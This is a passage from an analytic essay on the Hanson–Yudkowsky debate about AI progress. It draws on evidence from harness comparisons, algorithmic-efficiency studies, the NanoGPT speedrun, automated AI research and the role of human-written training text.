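In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's harness. *Inside Claude Code* gives its size as more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* describes how the harness collects recent changes to the user's project, adds descriptions of about 40 tools and a set of permission rules, and sends everything to the model. When the conversation gets too long, the harness has the older part summarised. Most of this would be useful for many kinds of work, but some is specific to programming.

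The line count is a poor guide to how much people wrote, because it includes code written by Claude and leaves out code the team discarded. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed members of the team, reports that Claude now produces 65% of the team's product changes. Cherny says in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* that no part of the program had existed six months earlier.

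Gary Marcus saw the leak as proof that he had been right for 25 years. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued that Claude Code works better because it is neurosymbolic (it combines a neural network with explicit rules), not because of scaling. He pointed to a 3,167-line piece of code with 486 branch points, much of it in if-then form. He concluded that adding some symbolic AI can achieve a lot more than scaling alone.

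If Marcus is right about Claude Code, the same model should do clearly worse in a much simpler harness. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Its simple harness, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the results, nearly an even split. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's own harness. However, METR noted that people normally use these products interactively, whereas the models in its tests had no help from a user.

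Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code and two other harnesses. One of the other two, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. On 45 hard repairs to real software, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code and 37 with mini-SWE-agent. Across all the models, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Claude Opus 5 did about as well with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

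*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found similar results with three other models on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because all three were strong models of the same generation. In both studies, the harness sometimes greatly affected cost.

Harnesses did matter when they prevented a particular failure. Liu and Han found that one model's success rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not let it continue answers that had reached a length limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to 20,480 tokens of context, the text it can work with at once. Shortening old tool results and intervening when the model got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The improvement was big, but it came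 from general methods of managing memory, under a restriction most users don't face.

Older models also seem to have depended more on their harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8%, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Different teams reported these scores, so they are less reliable than a controlled comparison.

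Marcus still has a reasonable defence, because even mini-SWE-agent lets the model use a command line to run compilers, search tools and much other hand-written software. None of these comparisons removes all of that software, and without any of it a model would probably do much worse at a million-row calculation. So he is right that explicit code is important. But people wrote most of that code for human programmers, and it works for any subject, so it gives little support to the idea that developers must write down what the machine knows.

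### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation's September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to show a far larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses on the puzzle games, which come without instructions. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories (compaction).

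| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart but come from different effort settings. At the high setting, the gap is 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher and cost less with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one.

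OpenAI had already studied this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to shorten the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

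Neither change gives a model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. So the gap shows that a small amount of general machinery can matter enormously, but not that people had to write knowledge of the puzzles into the system. The hand-made harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 with only one of two games was different, because its developers had particular games in mind.

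The gap also doesn't measure how much of Astra's ability comes from hand-written code, and the ablations of the draughts program had the same limitation. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning is especially damaging. Sol had the same two features but scored only 38.3%, which suggests that improvements in the model account for much of Astra's success, although the two scores come from different sets of games. ARC Prize also squares efficiency, which can exaggerate differences. A player who needs 25% more actions than the human standard on every level scores only 64%.

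ARC Prize prefers to compare companies' models using the standard harness, which is a reasonable way to keep the comparison equal, and believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But OpenAI's harness is closer to the conditions of the human players whose results set the standard, because they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Human developers might once have written these programs. They contained knowledge specific to that game, which the model had worked out by playing.

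The result also bears on Patel's argument. With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, so it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. However, OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, and these games have fixed rules and clear endings, while a job has neither and may take months to learn. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

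### The layers compared

Several of the layers contain both general machinery and subject knowledge. The cost figures include some computing and engineering as well as writing.

| Layer | Size or cost | General machinery | Knowledge of particular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and training code | 200 lines at minimum, about 8,000 for a small chatbot, far more at large companies | Nearly all of it | Almost none |
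| Rules for choosing text | A modest number of filters and proportions | Removing repeated or poor text | Shares of mathematics, code and languages |
| Example answers and grading guides | Part of an estimated $50 million or more for Llama 3.1 | Grading software | Most of the answers and criteria |
| Practice environments | Over $1 billion in a year, reportedly discussed at Anthropic | Copies of common programs | Documents, tasks and checks |
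| Written principles | 16 in a 2022 experiment, much longer documents since | Values and priorities | Guidance on fields such as medicine |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 169 and 851 lines in Claude Code in September 2025, with over 80% of the prompt later removed for new models | How to use tools and deal with users | Programming habits |
| Skill files | From a few lines to many files for each team | Little | Nearly all of it |
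| Harness | About 512,000 lines in Claude Code, some of them written by AI | Memory, permissions and most tools | Support for programming |

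## Has progress come from a few large insights or many small ones?

Karpathy could fit the training code for a small language model into 200 lines because other researchers had already worked out what to put in them. If most of the gains came from a few ideas, a small team could get a long way by finding the next few. Yudkowsky expected this, and guessed that about ten insights were missing. Hanson's view was that a small team is unlikely to find enough improvements alone, which would follow if the gains came from hundreds of small ones.

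Hanson thought the sizes of insights probably followed something like a power law, with many small insights and a few large ones. One great discovery would therefore not refute his view. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the total gain comes from the few largest insights.

Efficiency gains multiply, which affects how to divide credit among the ideas behind them. Suppose researchers learn to train the same model with a thousandth of the computation. Three ideas that each cut the computation tenfold would be enough, but so would about 73 ideas that each make training 10% more efficient. Researchers therefore usually compare the logarithms of the gains, so a tenfold saving counts as a third of a thousandfold one, and a twofold saving as a tenth.

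*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that progress has looked much more like Hanson's view, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little changes. Altman was well placed to know, but his remark doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### What made training more efficient?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula to the models' errors in predicting text:

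L = A·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) / N^α + B·e^(−b(Y − Y₀)) / D^β

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and Y is the year. The other letters are constants, with Y₀ as the starting year. The error falls as models get larger and are trained on more text. It also falls each year for a model of the same size, which Ho and colleagues attributed to better methods.

Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Developers also used about a million times more computation over the same period, and Ho and colleagues credited scale with 60–95% of the improvement in performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this eight-month halving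 time with two other estimates, which imply halving times of 6 and 7½ months.

In a separate version of the formula, the transformer accounted for a saving of about 7 times, or a fifth of the total on the logarithmic scale. The remaining four fifths look like Hanson's long tail of small improvements, but they could also include several large jumps, which the formula would smooth out because it assumes that methods improve by a steady percentage each year. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that experiments were a better way to measure individual innovations.

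In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements individually cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so some of the improvements presumably solve the same problems.

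Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a factor of 100. They found a likely source for much of the rest when they varied the size of the models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They then extended the trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023:

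| Change | Saving at the 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row refers to a correction in 2022. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to spend most of any extra computation on larger models, until new experiments showed that they should increase the training text in proportion to model size. On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the gains, which is far closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's.

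### Why the answer changes with scale

Some improvements save the same fraction of computation in every training run, while others save more as the runs get larger. Suppose that an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.06), where C is the amount of computation, and a transformer's in proportion to C^(−0.09). If the two do equally well at some small amount C₀, the transformer's saving at the LSTM's computation C is

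(C / C₀)^(1 − 0.06/0.09) = (C / C₀)^(1/3)

With these invented exponents, the transformer saves a factor of 10 when C is a thousand times C₀, and a factor of 100 when it is a million times C₀. The transformer would look like one of several useful improvements to a researcher with a small computer, but far more important than the others to a company with a large one.

This also makes it hard to say when progress happened. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains larger and larger transformers, all of the same improved type. The company's methods seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The company may have had no new ideas, and the apparent progress comes from using an old one on bigger computers.

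The exact numbers in the table are uncertain. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, and the two big changes still explained most of the gains. But this test doesn't rule out that the trend changes at untested scales, or that a large LSTM could have done much better with better tuning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from published test scores, lacked the data to check whether progress depends on scale.

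The transformer may also have been more than one insight. Translation researchers had introduced attention, its central mechanism, about three years earlier, and the transformer combined it with several other ideas. Counting these separately gives perhaps half a dozen insights, which is still much closer to Yudkowsky's guess of ten than to Hanson's "thousands of small insights".

### The part that came from better text

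Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on text. Millidge (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text was the main cause of progress. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of design and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

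Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for newer designs. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The people who made the 2025 collection started from a much larger part of the Internet and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. The two gains were largely independent, so an old design benefited from new text about as much as a new design did.

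This result is compatible with a large role for the transformer, because the oldest design in the comparison, GPT-2, was already a transformer. The result mostly covers progress since GPT-2. Together, the best text and design improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, much slower than the trend of about 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues had found.

Scale could change this answer too. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost everything. They also think newer designs may be valuable mainly because they make huge training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small runs. Experiments on small models don't measure that benefit.

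Improvements in training text are hard to count as insights. The idea of training a program to choose good pages is simple, but people had to collect the pages, compare many filters and keep the ones that worked. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages. Choosing more carefully from a fixed archive has a limited benefit, so this source of progress may run out unless developers find or generate more text.

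### A race to train a small model

Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small version of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the contest's public code repository, lists the rules. Contestants use eight identical Nvidia chips and must reach a fixed level of error on web text. They can change almost anything except the text, so the contest excludes the improvements that mattered most in Patel and Han's experiment.

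According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, counting the starting time. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times. Jordan's list of early records shows where the biggest gains came from:

| Date | Main change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Several changes to the network's design | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 times |
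| June 2024 | Tuned settings and a better way to represent word order | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 times |
| November 2024 | A new software library for attention, with much longer passages of text | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 times |
| November 2024 | Extra connections that skip layers, plus two adjustments | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 times |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new method of adjusting the parameters | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 times |

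Together, these five records gave a 5-fold speed-up, a little under half of the total on the logarithmic scale. The others averaged less than 3% each. The biggest record accounts for only about 11% of the total, and it combined several changes. This is much closer to Hanson's distribution, with a few moderately large steps and a long tail of small ones.

METR also sorted the records by originality, with help from Claude Code. Simple or moderately difficult changes, such as upgrading a library or adjusting a known technique, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. When METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas, existing techniques used unchanged gave a speed-up of 6.7 times, modified techniques 3.0 times, and techniques invented for the contest 1.6 times.

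The contest therefore understates how much insight its programs contain. Copying a technique from a published paper is a small contribution to the contest, but the technique may have been a major discovery when it was published. The contest also began seven years after the transformer appeared, so the starting program already included the most important step.

Its small scale is another limitation. Jordan tried the program from October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the small model has. It matched the original GPT-2 of that size on one test for $233, while an ordinary program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then, the contestants had made training the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster. The two comparisons differ in other ways, but they suggest that much of the gain survived at the larger size. Jordan thinks some of the tricks probably won't work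 at larger scales. Muon evidently does, since the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

Later records have been harder to set. The time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, and then contestants brought it down to 2 minutes 20 seconds, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. In May 2026, three Yale students described in *modded nanoGPT WR* how they had cut the time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. The list of records leaves out such failures, so it is a poor guide to how much work each improvement took.

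### Did GPT-4 turn out to be simple?

In 2023 a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed that GPT-4 owed its strength to a hundred small changes. The commenter thought GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using more computation and in the engineering needed to use it. The first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy workarounds, which people remove once they understand the system better, as happened when AlphaGo Zero simplified AlphaGo. The commenter bet that within two to three years, someone would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple source code and at most two new insights since GPT-3.

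The part about performance came true in about a year. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and reported that it was comparable to GPT-4 on many tests. It used a standard transformer design with minor changes.

The part about efficiency is harder to check, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation GPT-4 took. Outside estimates suggest that Llama 3.1 used more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, did at least as well as the original GPT-4 and, by similar estimates, used several times less computation. But it was less simple, because it divided its network into many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each token, and used a new form of attention. Epoch AI nevertheless finds that, as an algorithm, DeepSeek-V3 doesn't look very different even from GPT-2, which is nearly six years older.

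So the commenter was mostly right, although it is debatable whether any one system met every condition by 2026. But the prediction covers only the code that defines and trains the model, not the software that runs the chips or prepares the text. Simple code is also weak evidence that only a few insights were needed, since people may have tried hundreds of variations to find it.

### AI systems as the researchers

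A seed AI would have to find such improvements itself. The training contest gives some idea of how well AI systems can do this, because the organisers check each record and people have already found most of the easy gains.

METR counted four records up to April 2026 that list an AI system alongside a human contributor. *Aster* (2026), by the developers of one of these systems, puts the gains from three of them at 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. That system, also called Aster, achieved its 1.6% in eight rounds of attempts, mainly by making the program use the chips' memory more efficiently. Another system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months.

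METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but thought they looked much like randomly chosen recent human contributions, so they are poor evidence that AI systems have shallower ideas than people. Nobody has published how much computation the systems used or how much their human partners guided them, and METR warns that the models may have learned some of the relevant ideas from their training data.

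Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on a version of the contest where they could change little besides the method of adjusting the parameters. The goal was to use as few training steps as possible. Both systems beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Claude Code reached 2,930. That 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips. These are the company's own figures. The trial shows that AI systems can find small improvements without a person suggesting each one, at least when a computer can measure the result within minutes.

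The gains may be getting larger. Wang (2026) reported on social media in June that the company Recursive had used AI to cut the record in the main contest from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That is about 3%, but it is only one result.

All of these systems improved a tiny language model rather than themselves. An improvement feeds back only if it also works on large models and a company uses it to train the next AI system that does research. Muon has already moved from the contest to large models, so such a transfer is possible, but people invented Muon and decided to adopt it.

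Whether the feedback would continue depends on how much progress extra research produces. Suppose that making AI software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling the research produces only half a doubling in efficiency, the next round produces a quarter, and the effect dies out once the software reaches four times its original efficiency. If doubling the research produces 1.2 doublings, the next round produces 1.44, and progress accelerates. This is a more exact form of Yudkowsky's argument that the feedback would either die out or lead to foom. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates of how many efficiency doublings each doubling of research produces fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

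Those estimates mostly assume that research can replace computation. If two changes produced most past gains, and did so only because companies kept buying more chips, a million AI researchers with the same chips might achieve much less than the trend suggests. Epoch AI regards this as a real reason to doubt a rapid acceleration, but thinks the evidence for it is weak and that AI researchers might find ways around the problem.

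Better data could be one of those ways. Patel and Han mention that automated researchers could choose text by trial and error, training small models on different selections and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would probably not stop AI from accelerating its own development, though it would slow the process.

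Yudkowsky's small team with one computer would have the more basic problem that its tests could miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. An AI with only that computer might invent the successor to the transformer, find that it did slightly worse than the old design, and discard it.

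## Do language models support Hanson or Yudkowsky?

People wrote almost all of the text that language models learn from, but they wrote it for other people to read. If this text counts as hand-built knowledge, language models contain far more of it than Cyc ever did, and they support Hanson's view. If it doesn't, language models are fairly short programs that got nearly all their knowledge from training, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

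### What would the text have cost?

The best reason to count the text is how much work went into it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have had to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed the writers typed 30 words a minute, which leaves no time for thinking, and earned $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For every model, the text would still have cost more than the training, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much.

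We can apply the same rates to Llama 3, assuming that a token is about three quarters of a word:

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words ÷ 1,800 words an hour ≈ 6.3 billion hours

That is about 3 million working years, over 1,500 times as much work as went into Cyc, and it would cost about $24 billion. The true cost could be far higher. By this method the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. At that price per word, Llama 3's text would cost about $9 trillion. But most web pages are written with much less care than an encyclopedia article, and many repeat one another.

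A team building a language model in a world without writing would have to pay people to write its training text. Actual developers have collected most of that text for almost nothing, so the cost of producing it doesn't measure how much an AI company has to write.

Kandpal and Raffel want companies to pay the people who write training text, but they also describe the opposing view, that this text is like the material people study. They imagine a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's products faster and gets a promotion. She doesn't owe the blogger a share of her raise. Nobody would say the blogger had programmed her either, because she had to understand the post and work out where to use it.

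The estimate is also based on the amount of text developers used, which may be far more than a better learner would need. Contestants in the BabyLM challenge train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. That much text would cost about $214,000 at the same rates. Models trained on so little text are much weaker than the leading ones, but children show that a learner can learn more from it than these models do.

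Programmers do not hand-code the knowledge in the training text, so it adds almost nothing to the amount they must write, which favours Yudkowsky. But the machine does not discover that knowledge for itself either. It inherits a huge amount from human culture, and Hanson said in 2011 that a machine would need such an inheritance.

This inheritance of text would be less useful to a small team if the team had to pay for it. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train language models. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of them, and more than all of it for three. Some publishers already sell licences to AI companies, and several lawsuits over unlicensed text were still in progress when Kandpal and Raffel wrote. If courts required payment for all of the text, a small team building an AGI in a basement might be unable to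 afford it.

### Would a better system do without it?

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that people use Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson to justify training ever larger language models. Sutton was not sure that these models were an example of the lesson. They use massive computation, but he called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, because such systems can get more data after the data on the Internet runs out. If that happens, language models will have been overtaken as the hand-written chess programs were.

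Patel thought human text could still be the right place to start. A model that has read a lot of mathematics already gets some answers right, so later training has successes to reinforce. Sutton replied that in every earlier case, people could have started with human knowledge and then switched to a method that scales, but in practice this had "always turned out to be bad". He guessed that people get locked into their first approach. DeepMind's work on Go is a counterexample, because the team started with human games, used them to beat Lee Sedol and dropped them a year later.

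Sutton's deeper objection was that imitating text gives a model no way to find out whether it is right. A model trained on what people said can predict what they would say about a falling glass but, in his view, it can't predict what the glass will do. The distinction is less sharp than he makes it, since much text describes what happened next. It matters more for things that nobody writes down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

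In the interview, Patel also returned to the old argument about culture. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely. People have to copy their elders first, and the method improves over generations. Sutton agreed, but considered this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. If researchers understood a squirrel, he said, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That puts him further from Hanson than Yudkowsky is. Yudkowsky thought the small difference between chimpanzees and people mattered most.

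Sutton had already described his alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. They proposed systems that keep learning for months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world instead of experts' opinions. For example, an expert who grades cake recipes by reading them can only reward recipes that look good to them, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good, even if the recipe looked absurd.

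People would still choose the goals. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust that reward when the user complained. Silver and Sutton think a little human data could direct a lot of learning this way. They argue that imitation alone can't go beyond what people already believe. A system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and only experiments could have taken it further.

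Their main example of the new approach still began with human work. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. People therefore wrote only about one proof in a thousand. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first round of funding.

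### How much data is "zero data"?

Some researchers say they have already done without human data. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming puzzles that it invented. Each puzzle consists of a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles every number in a list, for example, the input might be 1, 2, 3 and the output 2, 4, 6. The training software hides one of the three parts, and the model has to work it out from the other two. The software then runs the program to check the answer, so no person has to mark it.

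The model also earns a reward for inventing useful puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle that the model solves once in four attempts scores 0.75, while one it always or never solves scores zero. This encourages the model to propose puzzles that are difficult but solvable, and the puzzles can get harder as it improves.

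The best model trained with this method scored an average of 1.8 points higher on mathematics and programming tests than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Its mathematics scores are especially interesting because it had practised only on programs.

But Zhao and colleagues started with models already pretrained on human text, so "zero data" describes only the later stage of training. Their results also suggest that the starting model matters. The gains were 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. A version with extra pretraining on code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

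AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because every game of Go produces a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model with random parameters would hardly ever write a program that runs, so it would have almost no puzzles to learn from. Training on human text first makes its own attempts useful. This resembles Lenat's plan, except that the initial knowledge comes from text that nobody had to write for the machine.

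### Four predictions from 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky made several claims about Cyc and about shared knowledge that are now possible to check.

| Prediction | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge" | Hanson | Wrong |
| AIs that can use Cyc "should be feasible well before" AIs that can use ordinary writing | Hanson | Wrong for general systems |
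| Cyc knows "certainly nothing about the real world" | Yudkowsky | Too strong, but right about Cyc's prospects |
| Sharing content between AIs is "more difficult and less likely than it might sound" | Yudkowsky | Mostly wrong |

Knowing a lot did turn out to be important, as Hanson's first prediction assumed, but the leading language models were built without Cyc. Hanson had thought that no other source came close to Cyc's size, scope and integration. One of his readers pointed out at the time that Google had copied the Internet and scanned a large share of the world's books, and had shown little interest in Cyc. The reader was right about where the knowledge would come from. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions took ten tokens, Cyc would be about 0.002% as long as Llama 3's training text.

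The second prediction is trivially true, because Cyc's own inference engines were using its assertions in the 1980s. But Hanson meant AI systems in general, and those learned from ordinary writing first. He was right that Cyc's assertions were easier to parse, but parsing wasn't the main obstacle, as Marcello had argued with his book of Go problems.

Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc would not lead to AGI, but his explanation, that its symbols meant nothing without their English names, is harder to judge. Cyc helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients and answered chemistry questions, but people read the symbols and translated the questions.

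Language models learn under almost the same conditions. The software around a model turns each token into an arbitrary number, so the model receives something like 9,412 instead of the word "glass". If developers shuffled all the numbers before training, the model would learn just as well. Yet models trained only on text can answer new questions about glasses. They must get the meaning from how the numbers occur together, much as the commenter who brought up cryptography had suggested. So a lack of contact with real glasses can't fully explain Cyc's failure. Cyc also had far less material and no good method for learning from it.

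The fourth prediction was about whether one AI could use what another had learned. Yudkowsky expected this to be hard even for two AIs with the same design. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Hanson expected sharing to get easier as AI designs became more alike, as car designs did after an early period when some cars ran on steam.

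Designs did become more alike, and developers now routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. 1a3orn's 2023 review of the debate therefore calls Hanson the clear winner. Some readers disagreed, because companies still train most new models from scratch. Others pointed out that one can combine two models by averaging their parameters, but this generally works only if both started as copies of the same partly trained model.

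If one model has learned that a certain restaurant uses toughened glasses, nobody can easily find the parameters that store this fact and copy them into a model that another company trained separately. But the first model can write the fact down, and the second can read it. By 2023, hobbyists were improving versions of Llama by training them on GPT-4's answers. Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained systems cannot easily share their internal concepts, but he missed that they would share a language because they had all learned from human text.

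### Three verdicts

In the 2023 review, the reviewer concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. Yudkowsky is judged more accurate on Cyc, and Hanson on the sharing of knowledge and the importance of computing power. The reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened, which is a sensible test for predictions that were not very precise.

The reviewer found the value of human knowledge hard to judge, because AlphaGo Zero had favoured Yudkowsky and GPT-4 favoured Hanson. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, even listed 18 authors for its data, more than for its architecture. The reviewer would give Hanson the advantage if language models turned out to matter more for AGI than AlphaGo Zero, but was unsure whether they would. The most general systems since then have been language models, which favours Hanson by this rule. However, developers now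 also train these models by trial and error on tasks that software can check, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method.

Yudkowsky reached a very different verdict, telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo that reality had proved to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He said GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and could do more kinds of work than he had expected. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. The reviewer could not find this argument in the book of the debate. The book does contain a prediction that an AI able to do biology research could also learn many other jobs, but that concerns the breadth of an AI's abilities, not the simplicity of its architecture.

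Yudkowsky has a good point about architecture, but he was wrong too, even if Hanson was more wrong. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought that even a primitive AI would need tremendous complexity, and GPT-3's design is far simpler than the one he described. His verdict also leaves out where GPT-3's knowledge came from. In 2017 he called humanity's accumulated skills "crap", yet GPT-3's developers relied on as much human writing as they could use.

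A commenter in a later discussion called the claim misleading, because the success of deep learning contradicts both men's views and mostly doesn't fall anywhere between them. This is the most convincing of the three verdicts. Yudkowsky was closer on how little people would have to write for the machine, while Hanson was closer on how much it would need from human culture and on the importance of computing power. In the debate, neither described a simple learner that becomes broadly capable by training on much of the Internet with an enormous number of chips.

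All three verdicts rely on hindsight. Another commenter complained that the predictions were too open to interpretation to score properly, and wanted probabilities stated in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who argued with Yudkowsky about how quickly AI would take off, had tried to avoid this problem by offering to bet on almost any measurable trend, but the two had trouble finding one they both cared about.

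### What would change their minds?

In 2017 Hanson said the best evidence of how complex a strong, broad system has to be is "the actual complexity observed in such systems". He thought the human brain was arguably one example. He suggested looking at the strongest and broadest systems that existed, even if they were far below AGI, until people built strong, broad artificial ones.

Whether language models support Hanson or Yudkowsky depends on what counts as complexity. The core training program is short, the harness may be half a million lines long, and the trained network has billions of parameters. The network may well contain the complicated combinations of simple tools that Hanson expected, but training produced them, so programmers did not have to manage that complexity by hand. Hanson's criterion would fit the dispute over hand-coding better if it counted only what people wrote.

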